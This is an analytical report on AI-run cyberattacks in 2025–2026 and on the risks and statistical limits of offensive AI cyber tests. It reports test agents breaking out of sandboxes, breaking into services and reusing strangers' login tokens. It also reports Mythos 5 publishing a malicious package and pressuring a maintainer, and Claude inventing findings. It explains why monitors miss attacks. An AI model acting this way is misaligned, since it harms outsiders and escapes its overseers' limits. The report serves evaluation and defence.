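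Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, exploiting weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. Claude worked autonomously between these decisions, so the campaign falls between an AI-assisted operation and an autonomous one.

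It is unclear what the 80 to 90% measures. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while people spent 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data, while people spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the shorter times go together and the longer times do too, people did only about 3 to 5% of the work by time. But a few minutes spent choosing which government agency to attack may matter more than hours spent exploring its network.

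Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down, according to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. ARTEMIS made the same kind of mistake on the university network.

Several security researchers outside Anthropic doubted the account when it appeared, because it gave them little to check. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could use to search their own logs for the same group. Its summary mentions "physically impossible request rates", but the detailed account describes several operations per second, which ordinary scanning software can manage without AI. Better evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote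 out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material itself and not just explaining things to an operator.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since naming victims could harm them. Anthropic informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations, which could compare its account with their own records. The account is also somewhat more credible because it includes Claude's errors, which make the campaign look less impressive.

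### Google's report of a fully automated attack

A year later, the November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how attackers use AI, described an attack in which nobody approved the individual stages. Google's analysts believe it was the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. The attackers' system studied newly published security updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked websites that had not installed the updates.

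The system's code contained comments in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. At least some attacks must have succeeded, but Google did not disclose how many, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). Without that number and the number of attempts, nobody outside Google can calculate a success rate.

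People built the system used in this attack, connected it to AI models and probably chose to concentrate on France. Computer worms have spread without human direction since the 1980s, but this system was new because AI models worked out the attacks themselves. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets when it published its previous edition two months earlier. Attackers may have begun using such systems that autumn, or Google may only then have found one.

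The system traded stealth for speed. Otto reports that such tools leave obvious traces even when they succeed, and Riley adds that this makes them easier to detect for now. Speed matters in this kind of attack because the attacker has to get in before the victim installs the update. In another case from 2026, attackers using AI agents took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details, according to ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*.

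AI also produces many attacks that don't work. The makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Counting AI-written attacks can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger, much as counting Claude's reported findings would have exaggerated the success of the 2025 campaign.

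### South Korean banks and ConnectWise

Two other cases from autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, a freely available system that directs AI models through security tests. It was developed in China and released in July 2026. By early October, seven South Korean financial institutions had disclosed breaches, according to *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026), by the security engineer Vehent. The American security company CrowdStrike found ARTEX files on the attacker's servers, and its *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) confirms that the attacker stole data.

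The attacks exposed customers' personal and credit card details and caused some outages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report. The attacker apparently had no specific plan to make money. The main model was DeepSeek V4.1-flash, which Vehent does not count among the most advanced. It was enough because the banks' services did not properly check who was allowed to see each customer's data. Vehent says security specialists have been reporting this kind of flaw for twenty years.

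Vehent argues that when attackers use open-weight models, no provider can notice the misuse and close their accounts. That is true if the attackers run the models on their own computers. But CrowdStrike thought this attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, in which case someone else was running the model and could have noticed.

The other case was an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that the attackers reached more than 2,250 tenants (the separate cloud environments of Microsoft's customers) and made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute.

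Most of these attempts failed. But the group gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, in several cases within three hours of first targeting them, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). The group's victims since September included government bodies and companies in defence, finance and energy.

Huntress, a second security company, examined its own records of the attack. *AI, Scripts, Operator* finds them consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent, but describes scripted tools steered by a human operator. The attack was therefore probably less autonomous than the one Google described, though it appears to have done more damage.

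### What the tests had anticipated

In 2025, attackers using Claude models older than Opus 4.6 stole data from real organisations. Yet AISI's first results from its simulated company networks, published six months after the September 2025 espionage campaign, would have suggested that such a campaign was beyond the models of the time. With 10 million tokens, even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged fewer than 10 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones.

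Part of the explanation is that people corrected Claude's errors and made the important decisions, whereas AISI's models worked alone. The attackers also had many targets and needed to succeed against only a few. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 organisations has about a 96% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). A tester who ran the same attacker against one typical organisation would probably see it fail.

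By autumn 2026, AI models had shown more capability in tests than in observed attacks. Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in April. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* reports that AISI found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could reliably carry out attacks that would take a person three hours; AISI had earlier forecast one hour. In May, Mythos Preview did well on ExploitBench, in which models start from the official patch for a flaw, much as the system Google described did. The browser component in that test is much harder to attack than most websites, so it was foreseeable that attackers would do something similar against easier targets.

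Tests had also shown that such attacks could be cheap. AISI's attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 each. At that price, an attacker can target thousands of organisations even if most attempts fail, as most of Storm-0940's did.

The tests were a poorer guide to how strong a model an attacker needs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did badly on The Last Ones, but the attacker in South Korea used another DeepSeek model to get data from services that the banks had left poorly protected. AISI did not design the range to test that kind of attack, so a low score on it gave the banks little reason to feel safe.

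The hardest tests measure whether a model can find zero-days or defeat well-protected products, but most attackers don't need to do either. According to Matthews, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, by the security company TrustedSec, similarly attributes the success of tools such as ARTEX to persistence and the number of attempts. Difficult tests are still useful for measuring the strongest models, but a model can fail all of them and still be dangerous to a badly defended company.

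### What the tests had not measured

The tests described so far fix the target in advance. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets, and their choices determined how difficult the attack was and how much harm it could do. Breaking into a badly protected supplier can be worth more than breaking into a well-protected bank, because the supplier may have access to hundreds of other companies. Storm-0940 benefited from this at ConnectWise. A success rate on a single network does not measure an attacker's skill at finding such a supplier.

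Most tests had also measured detection poorly, apart from the few with active defenders. The autumn cases suggest that detection depends heavily on the kind of attack. In South Korea the traffic came from dozens of addresses in several countries, and no single request looked suspicious, according to Vehent. Storm-0940 made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but if the group spread them evenly over 2,250 tenants, each received only about 1.3 a minute. Microsoft, which runs the service all the tenants use, could see the pattern much more easily than any one victim.

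After the attacks, Tracebit, a security company that sells decoys, ran ARTEX 59 times in a cloud environment containing them. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes, according to Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*. If ARTEX had a 5% chance of avoiding the decoys in each run, all 59 runs would hit one only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), so its true chance of avoiding them in this environment is probably below 5%. The test reveals little about attacks like those in South Korea, where the attacker could get data from the banks' ordinary services without exploring a network full of decoys.

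Detecting an attack also helps only if someone is there to respond. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) reports Microsoft's point that agents can work through weekends and holidays. The earlier intrusion at Hugging Face had already shown this, since most of it took place on a weekend.

Persistence, the ability to keep access after breaking in, matters especially to spies. Anthropic found signs that the group behind the 2025 campaign passed its access on to other teams for longer operations. Most tests stop as soon as the model reaches its goal, but CyberPersistBench measures persistence. Agents in that test rarely succeeded against built-in controls. Storm-0940, however, kept its access at many organisations, which an attacker with thousands of targets can do even with a low success rate.

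The tests had measured almost nothing about what attackers do with stolen data. On a range, the model gets full credit for reaching a database or recovering a flag, whatever the data would be worth. In 2025 Claude sorted stolen material by its value to intelligence work, which would otherwise take analysts a long time. The South Korean attacker exposed many people's financial details with no clear plan for using them. Both would count as successes on a range, although the consequences for the victims could be very different.

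Irregular recommends testing the whole system of model, tools and supporting software in realistic attacks. These tests would measure how visible an attack is in the model provider's and the target's logs, and which defences change the outcome. Irregular sells such simulations, but the 2026 cases support its recommendation, because the attackers in South Korea succeeded with a system built around a mid-range model.

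### Which attacks become public

The evidence includes only attacks that somebody noticed and decided to publish, which probably makes AI-run attacks look noisier (more likely to leave many traces) than they are. Suppose half of 100 attacks are noisy and half are quiet, and investigators find 80% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. They will report 40 noisy attacks and five quiet ones, so nearly nine in ten reported attacks will be noisy. Google's finding that autonomous attacks leave many traces may be partly a result of this difference in detection.

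In two of the best-documented cases, investigators relied on the attackers' mistakes. Google found the Russian-speaking operators' system on a server they had left exposed, and CrowdStrike found the files from the South Korean attacks in open directories. The most skilled groups are less likely to make such mistakes, so the public cases probably underrepresent them.

Each company also sees only some of what attackers do. Anthropic can observe the use of Claude but not of other companies' models. For the May edition of its tracker, Google drew on its investigations of break-ins, the use of its Gemini models and its own research. Irregular points out that an attacker who divides the work among several providers may look harmless to each of them.

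The names in a report can mislead readers about which model an attacker used or how many campaigns there were. Some headlines about the South Korean attacks mentioned Claude agents because the attacker had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But according to Bot Mutiny, some of those sessions ran on GLM-5.3 or Grok 4.6 instead of a Claude model. Security companies also give their own names to the groups they track. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) appeared eight days after Microsoft's report on Storm-0940, and anyone who counts such reports risks counting one campaign twice.

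The companies that publish these reports often have something to sell. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the threat alongside Google's AI defence product. Anthropic used its 2025 report to argue that the abilities attackers had misused also make Claude crucial for defence. This commercial interest gives companies a reason to emphasise what was new and alarming, so a second company's records, such as those of Huntress, are especially valuable. It does not make the accounts false, and Anthropic had to admit that its safeguards had failed to prevent the campaign.

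Companies also withhold details for security reasons. In May 2026 Google announced that it had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to exploit a zero-day with the help of AI, but shared little about the attackers or their target, as O'Brien (2026) reported. Hultquist called the case "the tip of the iceberg" and said there were good reasons for not disclosing more, according to The Signal's *Google* (2026). He may well be right on both points, but outsiders cannot check how many other cases there are.

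More AI-run attacks take place than are published, because some victims never notice and others stay silent. The success rate among published cases is probably too high, since few organisations announce an attack that failed. Microsoft's statement that most of Storm-0940's attempts failed is therefore unusually useful, and it would be more useful if Microsoft published the number of organisations breached alongside the number targeted.

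## Which risks a controlled test removes and which remain

Since attackers and their victims publish so little, governments and AI companies will keep relying on tests to find out what AI attackers can do. Most of the public tests hurt nobody, but in 2026 models from both Anthropic and OpenAI reached real systems during tests. Even when an exercise stays on its range, another state can become alarmed by it or learn from it.

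### Seven tests compared

| Test | Setting | Outside connection | Safeguards | Human supervision | Who could be harmed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked Shields 2026 | Cyber range, human teams | Encrypted links for participants | Not reported for the AI tools | Organisers throughout | Participants' own networks | No outside harm reported |
| Crossed Swords 2026 | Cyber range, people with AI agents | Not reported | Daybreak access, level not reported | "Human oversight", no details | Depends on the connection | No outside harm reported |
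| AISI's Zero Energy, November 2026 | Cyber range, AI alone | None | Off | AISI was introducing live monitoring | Nobody outside while the range stayed closed | Faulty set-up, no outside harm |
| ARTEMIS, 2025 | University network in use | Yes | Some agents refused the task | One researcher per agent, plus IT staff | Students and staff | No unsafe action seen |
| Irregular's tests, from April 2026 | Capture-the-flag tasks | Open by mistake | Filters off | No live monitoring | Anyone online | Models broke into real organisations |
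| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July 2026 | Puzzles built from real flaws | Blocked, but agents broke out | Off | Staff let the run continue after an alert | Hugging Face and other services | Intrusion into Hugging Face |
| AISI's July 2026 test | Cyber range, AI alone | Open on purpose | Cyber filters off | General security monitoring | Software developers and their users | Attempted attack, no harm found |

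The last three tests all reached outsiders. In each, the testers had switched off cyber safeguards and had no monitoring designed to follow the agents as they worked. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its models' actions. But missing safeguards do not fully explain the harm. AISI also switched them off for Zero Energy, where stronger models harmed nobody outside because the range had no internet connection.

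The university network was the most exposed target of the seven, yet nothing went wrong there while a researcher watched every agent. Other testers would find it hard to watch every agent, because the university study ran a few agents for hours while OpenAI launched tens of thousands. Monitoring software has its own difficulty, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, because it looks for signs of an attack, and nearly everything the model is supposed to do in a hacking test looks like one. The forbidden actions also tended to come late, often hundreds of steps into a run.

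### Why a simulated target is not enough

A test attack harms no outsider if the target is simulated, the attacking system cannot reach anything else, and nothing dangerous leaves the test afterwards. Each of these conditions failed at least once in 2026.

In one of Irregular's tests, the invented target company shared its name with a real but little-known web domain. The instructions gave the correct internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models attacked only those. Irregular normally checks for such name clashes but missed this one. It now recommends repeating the check before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after the testers have built the scenario.

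Irregular used the same scenario for several AI companies, so a single naming mistake sent different developers' models to the same website. The disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore partly about the same fault, and a count of failures should include it only once. Irregular traces the whole problem to one scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three. Irregular's account concentrates on the name clash, which may explain the difference.

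The assumption that the system could reach nothing else failed for three different reasons. Irregular's environment had a connection that nobody had noticed. AISI had opened one deliberately, and concedes that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them. Those barriers were never complete, because some tasks required extra software that an internal service supplied, and an agent that can reach such a service is isolated only to the extent that the service is.

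The name clash would have harmed nobody if the models had been offline. With an open connection, the chance of a harmful failure grows with the number of simulations. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it runs thousands of simulations before a typical release. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39).

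Dangerous material also left the tests. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had no information about, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company. In AISI's July test, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public during a separate run.

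A model may also keep habits it learned in a badly isolated environment. According to OpenAI, its agents that set up a new message board on 8 July used a model that had trained while the earlier board was running. This does not prove that the model learned the habit there, but it is a reason to check what a model was exposed to in training before giving it a cyber test.

Disconnecting a test from outside networks does not remove the risk from what people learn in it, including any zero-days, and that knowledge is the main source of strategic risk.

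### What watching states can learn

States watch each other's exercises. Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, told the state news agency TASS that Russia was closely watching all NATO manoeuvres and drawing conclusions from them. Announcing an exercise in advance also gives a rival's spies a date and a place to concentrate on.

The organisers publish some information themselves. The slides in Dall (2025), *Crossed Swords and AI*, marked unclassified, show that the exercise's director hoped to speed up decisions by automating parts of the process, with a person still involved. A rival learns from the slides what interests NATO's cyber centre, but not how to carry out or stop a particular attack.

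The more valuable secrets are practical, such as how participants divided work between people and agents, and where the agents failed. People from over 40 countries took such knowledge home from Crossed Swords 2026. If the agents ran on OpenAI's servers, the company may also hold records of what they did, which a spy could target too. However, an exercise built around a commercial model reveals less than one built around a secret tool, because rivals already know the model exists.

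### When an exercise looks like preparation for an attack

For years, Russian officials have accused NATO of rehearsing attacks on Russia. In TASS's *NATO ‘simulates’ cyberattacks on Kaliningrad, Moscow facilities* (2023), Deputy Foreign Minister Oleg Syromolotov claimed that exercises under NATO's auspices simulate attacks on state institutions in Kaliningrad and on Moscow's energy system. In TASS's *NATO involved in cyberattacks against Russia*, Zakharova called the Tallinn centre a "testing ground for intelligence and offensive operations" and said Locked Shields simulates attacks on Russian infrastructure.

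Zakharova's description of Locked Shields is misleading, because the blue teams in the exercise only defend. But the red team practises attacking power and telephone networks, and Crossed Swords helps train that team. A Russian officer inclined to assume the worst could find some support for her view in the published descriptions of the exercises.

Russian coverage of Crossed Swords 2026 shows how much a headline can change how an exercise comes across. On 22 November InoSMI, a Russian state-owned site that translates foreign articles, published Peter Suciu's *Учения у границ России* ("Exercises at Russia's borders", 2026), translated from the American magazine *The National Interest*. According to the article, participants carried out both offensive and defensive tasks, and people kept control of the AI agents. The title in the page's code is much milder and says only that NATO now uses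 OpenAI's Daybreak models.

This proves only that a Russian state-owned outlet presented the exercise to its readers as happening close to them, not that Russian commanders felt threatened or changed their plans. Nor does it show that AI made the exercise more alarming, since Syromolotov made a similar accusation in 2023, before AI agents had any published role in Crossed Swords. Officials' statements are somewhat better evidence of what the government thinks than a headline, but a government at war in Ukraine has reasons to portray NATO as the aggressor whatever it privately believes.

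The tone of Russian press coverage also varies, and it is a poor measure of how threatening an exercise is. In December 2026 the state broadcaster Vesti published Nikolaev's *НАТО провела крупнейшие в своей истории киберучения* (2026), a neutral report on NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise based on a statement from the alliance's press service. Yet Cyber Coalition gave Russia a clearer reason to complain. InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report, states that participants defended their own countries' systems instead of an invented state's, against an unnamed opponent who copied the methods of Russian intelligence services.

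A company's involvement can add to the suspicion. Veridica's *Is Russia preparing for Cheburnet?* describes an article in which Russia's acting chief diplomat in Estonia accused NATO and "big business" of taking part in cyberattacks on Russia. OpenAI's role in Crossed Swords easily fits that accusation, even though it presents Daybreak as a defensive programme.

### Published tests and tools that attackers can use

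A test can also spread an attack capability to people who took no part in it. For example, an attacker used ARTEX, a free security-testing system, against South Korean banks. Its developers may have meant it for defenders, but it can direct a model to carry out a crime as well as an authorised test.

Lohn points out that directed experiments and matches between AI systems easily generate data that helps improve AI. A range on which an attacker and a defender play thousands of matches could therefore produce training data for better attackers, even if the testers only wanted a score. Unlike a published success rate, the match records would show which steps worked, and another developer could use them to train a model.

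Keeping everything secret also hurts defenders. After the South Korean attacks, Tracebit could try ARTEX against its decoys only because ARTEX was public. A reasonable compromise is to immediately publish the scores, the conditions and how models failed, and to delay only the complete records of successful attacks. The model itself is harder to control, because if a developer improves an open-weight model by training it on a range and then releases it, nobody can withdraw the skill it gained.

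### Pressure to keep pace

When a government publishes a striking test result, its rivals have a reason to acquire the same capability. In *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, Huskaj (2026) concludes that AI favours attackers in the short term and influences competition between states. Under the theory that Lohn reviews, a technology that helps attackers more than defenders gives each side a greater incentive to attack. A rival may read that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range every time, overlook that nobody was defending it, and decide that waiting is too risky.

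States are in a hurry to adopt advanced AI. An American presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 committed the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay", according to Ondrejka's *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026). The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* also reported that, before the July summit, European governments were demanding access to the strongest American models while building defence AI of their own.

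It is much less clear that tests cause this hurry. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) mentions recent break-ins to American and Canadian systems in which attackers used AI. Such attacks, and the release of the models themselves, would push governments to act even if nobody ran another exercise. A test result may add to the pressure by quantifying a rival's progress, but none of these sources identifies a state that sped up its programme because of a test result.

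### Exercises as reassurance and deterrence

The organisers of allied exercises have a good answer to the charge that they are provoking Russia, because they announce the events, describe most of them as defensive and run them on their own networks. An announced exercise is harder to mistake for a surprise attack than unexplained activity on a foreign network, and it can also reassure allies. The Romanian Ministry of National Defence (2026) described its participation in Locked Shields as confirming its commitment to strengthening national cyber defences and working with other countries.

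Exercises may also deter enemies. Keinonen argues that a state must demonstrate some cyber power for its deterrence to be credible, which it can do by revealing successes from real cyber conflicts, showing its strength inside another state's networks, or disclosing selected capabilities in a simulation. Locked Shields fits deterrence by denial, which means persuading an enemy that an attack would fail. Crossed Swords is closer to deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate, so it is easier to interpret as a plan to attack.

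CFR's article on military cyber exercises quotes the line "You cannot parade computer code on the streets of Moscow". Smeets and Achberger suggest that a state could instead show itself stopping simulated malicious code in Moscow's transport system. But Russia would also learn that foreigners had built a model of that system.

It is hard to tell whether such signals deter rivals. An article in War on the Rocks explains that when an attack doesn't happen, a threat may have deterred it or the enemy may never have planned it. In cyberspace, states often cannot see what capabilities a rival has. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence* calls the deterrent effect of offensive cyber capabilities ambiguous and difficult to assess. It is just as uncertain whether exercises provoke rivals. The evidence for both effects is mostly what governments say in public, so neither should be assumed.

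Organisers can still make a serious misunderstanding less likely by not copying an identifiable country's infrastructure unless the training requires it, and by stating publicly whether AI agents act only with a person's approval. These steps would not satisfy a government determined to complain.

### The cost of not testing

Cancelling tests would remove these risks but create others. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when senior officials had to manage a crisis involving a model they could not evaluate. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis without attacking any computers. RAND Europe, a research institute, ran three such exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a programme with AISI and the Canadian institute Mila.

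In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no overall picture of how exposed their critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks.

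Halfway through the exercise, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its influence over FlowGPT's developer. This is a strong argument for testing early. A government that learns about a closed model's abilities late can still press the company to restrict it, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, a test can only help defenders prepare.

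The officials wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks, and some of their proposals included simulated attacks on critical systems. The exercises are better evidence of how officials struggle without such capacity than of how much it would have helped. The scenario left them without a reliable evaluation from the start, so their request for one is unsurprising. AISI, which helped develop the exercises, also carries out evaluations of this kind. A useful follow-up would give half the groups an independent test result, perhaps a flawed one, and compare their decisions with those of the other groups.

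Stopping cyber tests would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from affecting outsiders. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet in ordinary training could not reach the files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal service to get them. Later that month, agents doing other research work used strangers' exposed login tokens to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no link between that activity and the July intrusion. A company that trained such agents without testing their cyber skills would still run many of the same risks and would know less about them.

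AISI similarly argues that its work exists to uncover dangerous behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. Its July test did uncover such behaviour, but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 deceived and pressured had never agreed to take part. AISI later produced the same kind of attack in simulated scenarios, without exposing outsiders to it. It knew which situations to simulate partly because of the incident, so simulations could not simply have replaced the July test, though they can replace much of the testing that follows it.

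Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test because real attackers use it. In those cases, testers can allow only the few outside services that the task needs. AISI already restricted connections this way in its other evaluations before July, and is now building the same controls into its cyber ranges.

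## When a test result says something about real operations

Cutting a test off from the internet protects outsiders but makes the test less like a real attack. Testers face similar trade-offs when they choose a target, set a budget and decide whether to include defenders. Testers in the cases described so far made these choices very differently, so their results support different conclusions.

| Case | Target | Who could respond | Compared with | Amount of evidence |
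|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed Swords 2026 | Cyber range | Human opponents | Nothing published | No results published |
| Zero Energy | Simulated company network | Nobody, only automatic security software | Earlier OpenAI models | 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | Simulated networks | AI defenders | Same attacker without defenders | Apparently one run per set-up |
| FrontierCyber | Real products in a laboratory | Nobody | An earlier OpenAI model | 226 challenges |
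| ARTEMIS | University network in use | IT staff, who let the agents continue | Ten professionals | One run per version |
| Hugging Face intrusion | A working company | The company's security team | Nothing | One intrusion by hundreds of agents |

None of these cases combined a real target, defenders trying to stop the attack, and enough repetition to estimate a success rate. Zero Energy is the best evidence of what a model can do alone on a protected network, and ARTEMIS is the best comparison with human professionals.

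### What twelve attempts can establish

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate on that range could still be below 100%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². This chance is below 5% when p is below about 0.78, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 78%.

According to Epoch AI, every model except the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed all ten attempts on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial site. A model with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten in a row about 5% of the time, so a model that failed every attempt might still have a success rate of about a quarter.

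The newer checkpoint's three successes in ten attempts are limited evidence of progress. If it were no better than a model that failed all ten of its attempts, chance alone would give the newer checkpoint all three successes in their 20 combined attempts about 11% of the time (10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.11). The step counts are better evidence, because the models in AISI's March study never got past step three of seven.

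Many studies make even fewer attempts. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers describing 18 AI attack systems and found a median of five runs per model. If all five runs succeed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%, and if all five fail, it could be as high as 45%. AISI usually makes more attempts, but for three of the models on The Last Ones it averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five up to 100 million, the budget most relevant to a well-funded attacker.

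These bounds also hold only if the attempts are independent. They were not independent in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs or AISI's July test, where some agents built on what others had done.

Even if the attempts were independent, the 78% and 26% figures would apply only to the networks tested, because each test ran all its attempts on a single network. Suppose a model can always take over half of all company networks and never the other half. Twelve attempts on one network would either all succeed or all fail, so the tester would conclude that the success rate is above 78% or below 22%. Either conclusion would be correct for that network, but the model's success rate across all company networks is 50%.

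To generalise to other networks, a tester needs to try more networks rather than make more attempts on one. If AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all company networks, solving it would show, with 95% confidence, only that the model can solve more than 5% of them. To show that it can solve more than 90%, the model would have to solve all of 29 randomly chosen networks (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). But AISI built Zero Energy to be hard rather than picking it at random, so the NCSC's view about weaker networks is a judgement about how networks compare, not a statistical result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* similarly counts The Last Ones as a single task, despite its 32 steps, and leaves it out of an analysis that needs many tasks.

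### Why a failure proves less than a success

One clean success proves a model can complete the attack in that setting. A failure may mean the model lacks the skill, but it may also result from the budget, the setup or a faulty task.

A token limit explained one of GPT-5.5's failures. Limited to 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of AISI's six longest puzzles every time but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too.

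A test's setup includes the information the model receives. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of serious, already published flaws when given their official descriptions, and 7% without them. GPT-4 is now very old, but the gap shows how much a score can depend on a few lines of text.

Faulty tasks are also common. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the task descriptions in CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 past software flaws, were too vague to identify the intended flaw, so it treated 95% as the highest possible score. The share of impossible tasks is probably much larger in ExploitGym.

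A model's failure on a test is more informative if testers show that another model can succeed on it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but the Astra models later succeeded.

Testers can also check whether more tokens would still raise a model's score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the score at the token limit with the score at half the limit. A rise from 40% to 43%, for example, would mean growth of about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens (3 ÷ log₁₀ 2 ≈ 10). The study treats growth below one percentage point per tenfold increase as a sign that the score has levelled off.

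By this measure, all ten models in the study were still improving on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, so their scores are not the limit of their ability. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score before reaching 100 million tokens. That plateau is much better evidence that the model could not do more, although different tools or instructions might still have raised its score.

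It takes far less testing to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe, but successes need checking too, because a model can solve a simple puzzle by luck. The same study counts a puzzle as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. Luck is a less likely explanation for the takeover of a whole network, which requires many correct steps, but a single success still doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

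### Targets like those of interest

Most early studies tested models on targets unlike a company network. In all but two of the papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, the attacker faced one machine at a time. Capture-the-flag collections also include code-breaking and forensics, which matter less to most professional testers than misconfigurations and known flaws. The attackers in autumn 2026 also mostly exploited known or simple weaknesses. Puzzle scores can be misleading, as in the ARTEMIS study, where two systems with nearly equal scores performed very differently on the university's network.

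Real networks are also less predictable than most test targets. An exploit may work only some of the time, and it may crash the machine and close off that route for the rest of the attack. Ordinary users come and go, and their careless actions can give an attacker new openings. Happe and Cito recommend including these complications in tests even though they make results harder to reproduce.

However, realism can make a result harder to interpret. In Happe's early work, models attacked a training machine that had several flaws and kept choosing the same easy one, so the test didn't measure whether they could exploit the others. He and his colleagues then built a separate machine for each type of flaw. This measured individual skills better but was less realistic, because someone attacking a real target can choose the easiest flaw.

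*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns buyers that an AI penetration-testing system may look strong under controlled conditions and still be a poor choice for real work. It therefore proposes a procedure that testers can adapt to the kind of target they care about, instead of another fixed set of tasks.

### Defenders, or a clear statement that there were none

None of the test environments in Happe and Cito's review had an active defender, which can greatly change the result. On some networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the same attacker went from complete success to none once defenders covered every machine.

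A test without defenders can still be informative about poorly defended companies, provided the testers state the limitation, as AISI does.

### Budget, setup and safeguards

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends publishing scores across a range of compute budgets and comparing model generations at the same budgets. Scores across the range show what a rich attacker could do as well as what almost anyone could afford to do.

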